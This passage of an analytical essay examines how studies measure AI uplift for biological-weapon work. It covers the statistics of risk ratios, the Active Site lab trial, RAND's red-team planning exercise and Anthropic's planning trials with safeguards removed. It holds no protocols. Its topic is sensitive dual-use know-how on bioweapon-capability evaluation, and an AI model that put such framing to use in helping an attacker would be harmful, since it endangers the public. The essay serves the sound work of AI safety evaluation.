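| 80 weeks | 4 | 98.2% | almost 100% | 1.02 | 1.8 points |

The AI helps equally in every row. When it doubles the rate, the risk ratio equals one plus the share of the comparison arm that has not yet finished, so it falls from almost 2 towards 1 as the deadline gets later. The risk difference rises and then falls, peaking at 25 percentage points when half of the comparison arm has finished.

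*Population attributable fraction*, a paper on estimating deaths from a given cause, uses a formula that covers any change in speed. If people succeed h times as fast with AI,

risk ratio = (1 − exp(−hλT)) ÷ (1 − exp(−λT))

Medical researchers call h the hazard ratio. It is close to the risk ratio when few people have succeeded, but Dumas and Stensrud (2025) warn in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* that the two ratios diverge with longer follow-up or more events. People who succeed twice as fast are therefore not necessarily twice as likely to succeed.

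AI may also enable some people to succeed who otherwise never would. Let c be the share of people who could ever succeed, so that c × (1 − exp(−λT)) succeed by the deadline. If AI raises c from 50% to 70% without changing anyone's speed, the risk ratio is 1.4 at every deadline. Researchers need success rates at several times, not just at the end, to distinguish this effect from a gain in speed, because a risk ratio that comes only from speed shrinks towards 1 as time passes. Zhang and colleagues recorded scores at regular intervals on one of the question sets in their study of novices at a computer.

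### Learning and repeated attempts

The constant rate leaves out learning. It implies that someone who has practised for six weeks is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than someone who started today. Suppose instead that the rate starts at zero and rises steadily with practice, and that AI lets people both learn and work twice as fast. The share of the AI arm that has succeeded by week 4 then equals the share of the comparison arm that has succeeded by week 8. With a short deadline, the risk ratio is close to 4 instead of 2, because people in the AI arm learn faster as well as work faster.

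AI could also hinder learning if people follow its answers without understanding them. Suppose people with AI succeed at a steady rate of 0.1 per week, while the rate for people without it starts at zero and rises by 0.02 with each week of practice. After four weeks, 33% of the AI arm and 15% of the comparison arm have succeeded. The arms are level at 63% after 10 weeks, and after 20 weeks the comparison arm leads 98% to 86%.

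Differences in ability between participants can make AI's benefit appear to fade over time when it hasn't. Suppose half of the participants succeed at a rate of 0.3 per week without AI and the other half at 0.03, and that AI doubles both rates. At first the AI arm succeeds twice as fast as the comparison arm. After four weeks, the people still working in the AI arm succeed only about 1.2 times as fast as those still working in the comparison arm, even though AI still doubles each person's rate, because more of the AI arm's faster participants have already finished. Dumas and Stensrud describe the same problem in medicine and recommend comparing the share of each whole group that has had the outcome by a given time.

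A limit on attempts works much like a deadline. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the share of participants who succeed within n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose AI raises p from 20% to 40%. The risk ratio is 2 with one attempt, 1.37 with five (67% succeed without AI and 92% with it) and 1.11 with ten (89% and 99%).

Active Site allowed unlimited attempts and provided free materials, so people without AI could correct their mistakes by trial and error. If AI mainly improves early attempts, the trial could understate the risk ratio for someone who can make only one attempt and so has more need to get it right the first time.

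### Speed in the Active Site trial

In cell culture, Hong and colleagues found that the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier on average (confidence interval 1 to 11 days), taking 33.3 days compared with 39.3 without AI. These averages count people who never succeeded as taking the full 53 days of the study period. Half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31, and half of the comparison arm had by day 45.

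The constant-rate formula fits these results well. The two medians imply that people with AI succeeded about 1.45 times as fast. From those medians, the formula predicts final success rates of 69% and 56%, and the actual rates were 69% and 55%. If the study had run for 180 days and people had kept succeeding at the same pace, 98% of the AI arm and 94% of the comparison arm would have succeeded, and the risk ratio would have fallen from 1.25 to 1.05. That projection assumes that everyone could eventually succeed, which eight weeks of data can't establish.

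A gain in speed can leave little difference in the final success rate. In liquid handling, the median time to success was two days with AI and three without, but the final success rates were 82% and 78%. The evidence for faster success with AI is mixed, because a test comparing the whole course of success over time was significant (P = 0.016) but the difference in average time was not (P = 0.36).

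A rough way to see how much speed alone could explain is to apply the 1.45-fold gain from cell culture to the comparison arm's success rate in every task:

| Task | Comparison arm | AI arm, predicted from speed | AI arm, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 78% | 89% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 69% |
| Virus production | 12% | 17% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 26% | 16% |

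The prediction is close for virus production and measuring RNA, too high for handling liquids, and far too high for assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong advice. It could also explain why the risk difference was largest in cell culture while the risk ratio was higher for virus production. About half of the comparison arm succeeded at cell culture, and a gain in speed adds the most percentage points when the success rate is near half. But the intervals for all five tasks are compatible with no effect, so other explanations also fit the data.

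Times are not very informative for the harder tasks because so few people finished them. For all three core tasks together, the average time was about 52 of the 53 days in both arms. If 5% of people finished halfway through and the rest never finished, the average would fall by only 1.3 days. A large gain in speed among the few who succeeded could therefore go unnoticed.

People who succeeded at cell culture needed a median of three attempts with AI and four without. For liquid handling, the medians were five with AI and eight without, and for each of the other tasks they were two in both arms. These medians include only people who succeeded, and those people may differ between the arms. A low median in a hard task may also mean that people who needed more attempts ran out of time.

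### People who attended nearly every session

Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions. Among the other 128, split evenly between the arms, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 62.5% without. The risk ratio was 1.28 and the risk difference 17 percentage points (P = 0.025). The difference is statistically significant in this group but not among all participants.

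The result is informative because the main analysis includes people who hardly took part, so the AI had little chance to help them. A person determined to finish a project is probably more like a participant who came every day. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* similarly argues that it can be useful to estimate how well a drug would work if patients took it as prescribed.

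Random assignment made the full arms comparable, but not necessarily the people who stayed. Access to AI could have affected who left. If it kept struggling people from giving up, the remaining AI group would include more weak participants, and the estimate would be too low. If people left because the chatbot didn't help them, the estimate would be too high. Both arms ended with 64 people, but that doesn't rule out either possibility, since different kinds of people may have left each arm.

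Drug trials show how much people who follow instructions can differ from people who don't. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes a study in which women on a placebo who took less than 80% of their pills had twice the rate of hip fractures and 1.56 times the death rate of the others. The pills contained no drug, so the women must have differed in other ways. Unlike taking a placebo, attending a laboratory gives people time to practise, but regular attenders may also be more able or more determined.

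Researchers can partly correct for such differences. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) used weighting to estimate survival among people who kept taking a placebo in a trial of heart drugs. The method gives more weight to people who adhered but resemble those who didn't. It works only if researchers have measured the characteristics that matter. Active Site's test of nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture, but Active Site gave it at the end of the study, and 26 people have no score.

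The subgroup also adds less evidence than one might infer from its lower P value. Only two of the excluded people in each arm had succeeded at cell culture, so removing the 25 raised both success rates but only moved the risk ratio from 1.25 to 1.28. Two fewer successes in the AI arm would have raised the P value back above 0.05. On the three core tasks, the nine attenders who succeeded, four with AI and five without, were the same nine people as in the main analysis.

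### Limited hours and staged tasks

Participants had less time for some tasks than for others. The time analysis covers 53 days for cell culture, 44 for assembling DNA, 39 for virus production and 23 for measuring RNA, a task the team released late for logistical reasons. About 18% of the AI arm and 9% of the comparison arm reached the partway milestone in measuring RNA, but only 10% and 7% finished. Some of those who didn't finish may have needed more sessions. The difference between the arms at the milestone could be due to chance.

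Participants had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production, so those who succeeded sooner had more time for virus production. Half of the AI arm had at least 22 days left when they succeeded at cell culture, while half of the comparison arm had eight days or fewer left or never succeeded at it. The AI arm's higher success rate in virus production could therefore come partly from this extra time, even if the AI gave no better help with virus production itself. To measure that help separately, a study would have to start everyone on virus production at the same time.

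The team reduced the effect of a slow start at liquid handling by letting people move on to cell culture and assembling DNA even if they had not reached an easier intermediate standard by day 10. Without this rule, an early gain in speed could have affected every later task.

The ban on studying outside sessions limited both arms to 156 hours. Someone working 40 hours a week would use up that time in four weeks, but their cells would grow no faster, so a limit in hours can have a different effect from a limit in days. AI can reduce reading time but not the time cells take to grow.

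Such a ban is difficult to enforce, and Active Site's adherence survey covered AI use, so it didn't measure how much ordinary reading people did at home. If people without AI read more at home because they were falling behind, the measured difference would be smaller than if both groups had spent equal hours.

### What months of work could change

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* attributes the low success rates to difficult tasks, limited time and inexperience. A person with months to spend could make more attempts and gain experience. Suppose AI doubled the rate of success at the three core tasks, which the trial did not find. Starting from the comparison arm's 6.6%, the constant-rate formula gives these results:

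| Time | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 6.6% | 12.7% | 1.93 | 6 points |
| 1 year | 36% | 59% | 1.64 | 23 points |

More time would lower the risk ratio in this example but almost quadruple the risk difference. With still more time, the difference would shrink too, as the comparison arm caught up. Whether extra time increases the risk difference therefore depends on how much progress participants have already made.

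Outside a study, people may have no deadline, but they can lose interest or run out of money. If people succeed at a constant rate λ and give up at a constant rate g, the share who eventually succeed is λ ÷ (λ + g). Suppose people without AI would need 20 months on average to succeed but give up after an average of five. Then 20% succeed, and if AI doubles their speed, 33% do, a ratio of 1.67. If they would persist for 60 months on average, the shares are 75% and 86%, and the ratio is only 1.14. AI might also change how long people persist, by showing them progress or by sending them down a wrong path. A study that pays people to attend will largely miss this effect.

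AI users could also gain from a longer period in ways that the comparison arm couldn't. Righetti argues in an essay for METR (2026) that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that other developers may need months to build useful tools on top of a new model. A short trial would miss both gains. They could offset the comparison arm's tendency to catch up, but the size of that offset can't be estimated from Active Site's data.

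Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most forecasters thought success at the tasks in Active Site's eight-week trial would be strongly associated with novices completing a full project over several months. This judgement concerns overall ability and doesn't imply that the risk ratio would stay the same. The forecasters had also greatly overestimated success in the trial itself, with median predictions of 27% for the AI arm and 12% for the comparison arm. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials, which could test the association directly if they recorded success in both arms throughout.

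## What null results on planning tasks rule out

A null result on a planning task doesn't show that AI would not help anyone carry out the plan, though people often read it that way. The study may have been too small to detect AI's effect on planning, or AI may help with execution in ways that a written plan doesn't capture. Both objections apply to the best-known null result, from RAND's 2024 red-team study.

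### The RAND exercise

Mouton and colleagues set four scenarios, each describing an attacker's aims and resources. Three teams of three people wrote a plan for each scenario. One team had only the internet, and each of the other two also had an LLM. The LLMs, identified only as LLM A and LLM B, date from summer 2023. The researchers randomly assigned the 12 teams to a scenario and a form of access, and gave them seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per member.

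Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then gave final scores. A plan's overall score, its viability, combined its biological and operational scores:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that scores 3 on both halves of the project gets a 3 overall, but one that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, because a good plan for one half cannot make up for a hopeless plan for the other.

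| Access | Teams | Mean viability | Difference from internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either LLM | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

Teams with an LLM did slightly worse on average, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues don't give a confidence interval, but their published team scores imply one of about −1.2 to +0.8 points. A gain of 0.8 would have been substantial, since all 12 plans scored between 2.0 and 5.1. Mouton and colleagues put the smallest difference they could have detected at about 1 point, but the spread of the team scores suggests that a true difference of that size would have been significant only about half the time.

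Differences between teams mattered more than the LLMs did. Three extra teams, all with an LLM, worked on one of the scenarios. Two, whose members had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled with LLMs but had no background in biology or operations, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Judging by its chat logs, this team seems to have earned its score by reading the scientific literature carefully, not by using the LLM. It also finished late, and its plan missed the graders' discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, more than twice the measured effect of the AI.

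The models' safeguards also affected the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. LLM B was more willing to answer, but some of its users said checking its answers cancelled out the time it saved.

According to Walsh, RAND announced that LLMs "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a nonstate actor. In the study itself, Mouton and colleagues are more careful in places, writing that their results could not disprove the existence of risk. But they also conclude that planning such an attack was beyond the abilities of the LLMs of the time, which is a lot to infer from 12 teams. OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 likewise found no significant gain on written tasks, and was also too small to rule out a moderate one.

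### No significant difference is not the same as no difference

To show that an AI makes no important difference, a study needs a confidence interval that contains only effects too small to matter. For example, if a 50% increase in the success rate would matter, the upper limit of the interval for the risk ratio has to be below 1.5. The Active Site trial tested execution rather than planning, but it is a useful example because Hong and colleagues published the relevant calculations. Its risk ratio on the core tasks was 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which extends far above 1.5.

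A study's power is its chance of finding a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the comparison arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks, so about 75 people in each arm would give them 90% power. But only 6.6% of the comparison arm succeeded. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (a success rate of about 17% with AI). It had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a success rate of about 12%), so it would miss an effect of that size nearly two times in three.

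Suppose that before the trial someone thought the AI was equally likely to double the odds of success or to have no effect. Learning only that the result was not significant should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. Learning that the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm should lower it to just under 30%. If the trial had had 90% power, the lack of significance alone would have lowered it to about 10%.

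The forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it, which implies a risk difference of 15 percentage points and a risk ratio of 2.25. The trial's interval for the risk difference runs from roughly −10 to +7 points, so they clearly overestimated the gain in percentage points. They may still have been right about the ratio, because 2.25 lies inside the trial's interval for it.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and participants. For a typical task of this kind outside the trial, the model predicts a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right.) The model gives an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1. For completing all three core tasks, it estimates a ratio of 1.32,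 with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

The pooled estimate of 1.42 and the observed ratio of 0.79 measure different things, and their intervals both end at 2.62 by coincidence. Pooling uses more data than just the nine people who completed the core tasks. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and it assumes that results on one task are informative about another. The pooled estimate is a good reason not to treat the null result as proof that the AI was useless, but it doesn't establish that the AI helped, since its interval also includes 1.

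### Later planning trials found large gains

Anthropic has run several planning trials since RAND's exercise. Its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, explains in a post that Anthropic uses an internet-only comparison group because the internet is the easiest alternative to access.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a safety report published with the model, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 novices had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against detailed criteria. Average scores were 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reports a margin of ±13 points for the internet-only and Opus 4 groups. Even if those margins are standard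 errors, the least favourable reading, the 38-point gap between the two groups is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

In a later trial, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), people with PhD-level expertise instead had to write out the full laboratory procedure for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic compares the results with those of earlier models on this task, and in 2026 it reported a similar trial with Claude Mythos Preview. The table's internet-only scores for the expert trials with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 are calculated from the ratios Anthropic gives.

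| Participants | Model | Score with AI | Score with internet only | Ratio | Difference | Average critical failures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 25% | 1.70 | 17 points | – |
| Novices | Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 25% | 2.53 | 38 points | – |
| Experts | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 31% | 1.32 | 10 points | 9.6 |
| Experts | Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 27% | 1.82 | 22 points | 8.4 |
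| Experts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 34% | 1.97 | 33 points | 5.8 |
| Experts | Claude Mythos Preview | 64% | 37% | 1.73 | 27 points | 4.3 |

The ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5 come from different participants and different tasks, so they don't show that the newer model helped less. On the expert task, the ratio rose from 1.82 with Opus 4 to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, but that comparison is also imperfect because participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial.

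These ratios compare average scores, so they are not risk ratios. A critical failure is an error that would probably make the plan unworkable on its own. Every participant in the novice trial made at least one. If Anthropic had counted workable plans instead of points, both groups would have scored zero, and the trial would have been a null result. Opus 4.5 users still averaged 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18, and even the best plans written with Mythos Preview were not fully workable.

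Whether a model could reach the novice trial's thresholds also depended on the baseline. Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. But the internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, and no model could have reached the upper threshold. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

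Not every recent planning study found a gain in biology. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift, which they define as both statistically significant and large enough to matter, only for radiological plans. The biology result could mean that the gain was small or that the estimate was too imprecise. They also separated help with drafting from help with revising, which most studies combine. One group wrote plans with the model from the start, while another wrote plans without it and used it to revise them the next day. An AI might be poor at drafting a plan but good at finding the mistakes in one, and a study that tested only drafting would miss this.

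RAND's null result no longer shows how much AI helps with planning, because Anthropic's trials found gains and Zhang and colleagues found a large gain on computer-based tasks. Better models are probably the main reason for the change. Anthropic also removed the safeguards that had hindered RAND's teams and used different tasks and graders, which may also have contributed. Nobody can say how much each factor matters without repeating the RAND exercise with newer models.

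### From planning to execution

Even a planning study large enough to establish that AI doesn't improve plans wouldn't show whether AI helps with execution. To conclude that AI wouldn't help people finish the project either, one would usually have to assume that the plan was what limited success, that AI helps execution only by improving the plan, and that a plan's grade predicts practical success.

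If the plan is strictly the binding input, help with anything else achieves little, so it makes sense to measure only plans. The plans in RAND's study were certainly poor enough to stop a project. But people with a better plan may still lack skill or materials, and Mouton and colleagues expected execution to be harder than planning. They cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng's remark that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. In the Active Site trial, too, people with AI got further through the steps of each task but were no more likely to complete all three core tasks.

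An experiment could test whether planning limits participants' success by giving some of them an expert's plan and having the others write their own. If the expert's plan greatly raised success, planning would be a good place to look for uplift. If it changed little, neither a null result nor a large gain on a planning task would help much in predicting what happens in the laboratory.

When the plan isn't binding, the argument depends on AI having no other way to help, which is the weakest of the assumptions. People can ask a chatbot why an experiment failed, what a strange result means or what to try next. Suppose everyone starts with an equally good plan and each attempt to carry it out has a 10% chance of success. Without AI, 41% of people succeed within five attempts. If AI doesn't help on the first attempt but helps people learn from failures, so that each later attempt has a 20% chance,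 63% succeed. A perfect planning study would find no uplift, even though the risk ratio for success within five attempts is 1.54 and the risk difference is 22 percentage points.

Active Site's participants had AI beside them throughout the laboratory work, so the same chatbots provided both initial instructions and help with troubleshooting. The trial therefore can't show how much of the AI arm's faster success in cell culture came from better initial instructions and how much from troubleshooting. A study with four groups could separate these effects by giving people AI only while they plan, only while they work, at both stages or at neither. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately.

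AI can also do harm during the work by giving wrong advice, as it did in the DNA-assembly task, so a null result on planning rules out neither a gain nor a loss in execution.

The remaining assumption concerns the grade. Anthropic itself warns in the Opus 4.5 system card that success at writing a procedure may correlate poorly with success at carrying it out. One reason is that points add up while errors multiply. Suppose a plan has 18 places where it could contain a critical failure, all equally likely and independent of one another. The chance that it contains none depends on the average number of failures as follows:

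| Average critical failures | Chance of a plan with none |
|---|---|
| 9.6 | about 0.0001% |
| 5.8 | 0.09% |
| 4.3 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 1 | 36% |

Reducing the average number of fatal errors per plan from 9.6 to 5.8, the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's trials, would greatly improve the score but produce almost no workable plans. A grading scale could easily miss the more important reduction from two errors to one, which would triple the number of workable plans but improve the score only slightly. In reality, errors are not independent, and careful people make fewer of them, so the share of plans without fatal errors would be higher than the table suggests. People may also notice an error when an experiment fails and correct it, perhaps with the AI's help, in which case the error was not fatal.

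Imprecise grades also make null results more likely. Suppose AI improves the practical quality of plans by half a standard deviation, but the correlation between grade and quality is only 0.5. The average grade then rises by only a quarter of a standard deviation. A study needs about 250 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, compared with about 64 if the grade measured quality perfectly.

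Researchers could check a grading scale on harmless tasks by having competent people carry out plans that had received a wide range of grades. If high-graded plans succeeded much more often than low-graded ones, a null result on that scale would be more informative.

### What planning studies can show

Planning studies still have advantages. They are cheap and safe, and they can test the dangerous task itself, whereas a laboratory trial has to use harmless substitutes. They are also fast enough for a developer to repeat for each new model.

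Planning tasks can also reveal plans that could not work. If people with plenty of time and an AI without safeguards all write plans with several fatal errors, most of them would fail in practice unless they found the errors later. This is better evidence of safety than a non-significant difference between two groups, because it concerns how many people could succeed at all. It still requires a reasonable number of participants, which Reflection AI's trial of its Beam model lacked.

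Anthropic uses planning trials mainly to rule out danger. It considers written plans a much weaker proxy for real situations, which also require practical skill, access to materials and persistence, but it applies a similar threshold to them to be cautious. This is sensible when measuring how many people succeed, since most people with a good plan would still face those other obstacles. It is less safe for a ratio, which is how Anthropic states its thresholds, because the ratio for the whole project can be higher than the ratio for the plan if AI also helps people with those obstacles.

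A large gain in planning doesn't prove uplift in execution, but it removes one reason to think a model is safe. After the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* calls that decision largely justified, even though it finds no strong evidence in existing evaluations that LLMs enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It concludes that studies of people doing physical work are probably needed to settle the question. Anthropic says it doesn't know how measured uplift translates into the real world, and it has funded longer studies of the role of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

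## What lies between a plan and its execution

Novices answering biology questions at a computer were more than three times as accurate with AI as without it. In the Active Site laboratory, however, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without it. The small size of the laboratory trial doesn't fully explain the contrast. If AI had tripled the completion rate, about 20% of the AI arm would have completed all three tasks, but the upper limit of Hong and colleagues' confidence interval corresponds to about 17%.

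*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, concludes that the cognitive barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. On this view, a chatbot can supply knowledge but not manual skill. But a later analysis of the trial's notebooks and chat transcripts suggests that the null result arose partly because the AI often gave wrong advice on a step that needed no manual skill.

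### Tacit knowledge and its varieties

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by practice or from a teacher. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes three kinds, drawn from earlier research. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as a steady hand with small volumes of liquid. "Communal" tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members have worked out together how to do something.

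AI is likely to help to different degrees with expert judgement, physical skill and communal knowledge. A model can learn expert judgement from any text that records it. It can describe a movement, but the user still has to practise it. Communal knowledge is even harder to supply, because a person working alone with a chatbot has no experienced team to join.

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, makes the best-known case that tacit knowledge is a barrier to biological weapons. She argues from the history of state and terrorist programmes that they needed experienced people who worked together over long periods, as well as materials and published information, and that secrecy and poor management made this collaboration difficult. Her argument is therefore largely about communal knowledge, which a trial of people working alone on separate tasks doesn't test.

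Other writers emphasise judgement. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed and fix the next one. But this may be the kind of tacit knowledge that AI can most easily provide. The article reports that on virology troubleshooting questions written by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%, while experts averaged 22%. However, these questions already describe the failed experiment, and a novice at the bench would first have to notice which details matter.

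### Bodily skill in the Active Site trial

Participants in both arms of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn sterile technique, or how to judge the health of cells by eye, better from a demonstration than from a text conversation. They propose interfaces that can demonstrate such skills, for example through augmented reality.

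This finding fits the tacit-knowledge explanation but only weakly supports it. The AI arm could use chatbots from three developers, so favourable ratings for AI may have been split between them, while YouTube had no close rival. Both arms also had YouTube, so participants without AI could still learn any physical skill that video can teach.

Comparing the results with what the researchers had expected is more informative. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to estimate success at each core task.

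| Core task | Expected without AI | Actual without AI | Expected gain from AI | Actual gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 5 points | 14 points |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 27 points | −3 points |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 21 points | 6 points |

The gain from AI was largest in cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye. It should have been smallest there if a lack of hands-on skill were the main reason AI didn't help. The AI arm did worst, relative to both expectations and the comparison arm, in assembling DNA, where participants could do an essential part of the work at a computer. None of the three gains was statistically significant, so the pattern is only suggestive.

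Hong and colleagues say that people without AI did much better at cell culture than anticipated, and they take this as a challenge to the assumption that cell culture would be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. But their own planning figure of 53% was almost right. Either way, more than half of the novices learned the task within eight weeks without a teacher.

### Wrong advice before the bench

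In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the AI arm's work on the DNA-assembly task. They reconstructed participants' timelines and compared the chatbot conversations with the laboratory notebooks.

Before starting any bench work on this task, participants had to work out which of 17 pieces of DNA would join to form each of two target sequences, and which method would join them. They had all the sequences, so the problem was purely computational, and Rodriguez and colleagues expected a chatbot to solve it if given enough context.

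The original analysis suggested that participants had little trouble choosing the right materials. By its count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 people went on to succeed, about 21% of the 56, so most failures seemed to happen during the lab work.

But many of the 56 requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recorded which pieces and method each person used in their last attempt.

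| Stage reached in the AI arm | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI arm | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 people made a last attempt that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41%, about twice what the original coding implied. Of the 65 people who failed the task, 17 never requested materials, 31 used the wrong pieces or method, and 17 had a workable combination but still failed. Wrong choices account for nearly half of the failures, although some of those 31 people would probably have failed at the hands-on step anyway.

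Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which may explain why so many people chose badly. Hong and colleagues had also reported incorrect advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The participants may also have contributed to the problem. Some wrote poor prompts, which mid-2025 models handled much worse than later ones. An experienced biologist might have noticed that the suggested pieces would not fit together. The novices lacked that judgement, which is a form of tacit knowledge, so model error and missing tacit knowledge overlap as explanations. They still differ in practice, because a more accurate model would have solved this problem without making the user more skilled.

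Wrong advice explains why the AI arm didn't do better, but it may not explain why that arm did slightly worse than the comparison arm, in which 14 of 76 people succeeded, because the new count covers only people with AI. If people without AI also had a 41% success rate at the hands-on step, about 34 of them would have had a workable combination, compared with 29 in the AI arm. AI would then have been roughly as useful as the internet alone for finding a workable combination. Models that reliably found one could have given their users a large advantage.

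### How much better advice could have helped

The 41% rate comes from people who had solved the computational problem, not from a random sample. They may have been more careful or knowledgeable than the others, and so more likely to succeed at the bench too. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the other participants would have done with the right materials, so they describe the rate as a possible maximum.

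The coding may also have raised the figure. Only the last attempt counts, so someone who used the right pieces, made a manual error and then switched to the wrong pieces would be coded as having chosen the wrong pieces. With a sample of only 29, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 26% to 59% even if the sample had been random.

The possible effect of better advice can still be bounded. If the 31 people who used the wrong pieces or method had been given a workable combination, and nothing had changed in the comparison arm, the AI arm's success rate in DNA assembly would have depended on how those 31 did at the bench.

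| Hands-on success of the 31 | Success in the AI arm | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 0.85 |
| 21% (half the rate of the 29) | 24% | 1.30 |
| 41% (the same rate as the 29) | 32% | 1.75 |

In the first row, lack of bench skill would have made the advice irrelevant. In the last row, wrong advice would have hidden a sizeable benefit. The second row seems a more reasonable guess than either extreme, but the data can't confirm it.

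Better advice on this step would have had a smaller effect on the trial's main measure. Completing all three core tasks required assembling the DNA, so no more than 12 people in the AI arm could have completed all three. But participants also had to produce the virus, which only 18% of the AI arm managed. They received finished DNA for that task, so mistakes in choosing pieces can't explain the low rate.

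### Newer models on the same step

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested models from 2026 on the problem that so many participants had failed to solve. They report that these models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that models made in mid-2025, and that they give good advice more reliably when the prompt is poor. The researchers therefore expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

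No published human trial has yet confirmed this. A model that gives the right answer in a test removes one known obstacle, but participants would still have to ask the question, accept the answer and do the bench work. Human trials are also slow to organise. According to METR, the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work, so trial results are likely to describe models that developers have already replaced.

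The improvement also doesn't mean that the newest models can plan this kind of work in general. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 65 tasks in designing and assembling DNA. In 50 tasks, the system received an inventory of starting materials and had to write a complete procedure, which a computer simulation then carried out. In the other 15, it had to decide which DNA to build for a given scientific purpose.

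OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with an overall score of 30.6%, while the other systems scored between 8.6% and 22.2%. Failed procedures were often mostly correct, but a few incompatible choices ruined the result. These tasks were much harder than choosing from 17 ready-made pieces. Systems did well on several tasks where the request specified the desired result, as Active Site's two target sequences did, so a low overall score is consistent with good advice on the trial's problem.

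Astra's procedures worked 27% of the time on the 50 procedure-writing tasks, but with ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 at least once. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, ten attempts should have solved about 48, so some tasks were consistently too hard for it. A user has to find out which of the ten procedures works. A simulation can check them quickly, but a novice without one might have to test each at the bench, and each test could take days.

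### How quickly novices learn bench skills

Jia and colleagues question the other half of the tacit-knowledge explanation, that bench skills are slow to learn. Their essay, which SecureBio published in October 2026, argues that people treat "tacit knowledge" as one large barrier when it covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long a beginner needs for each:

| Skill | Time to learn |
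|---|---|
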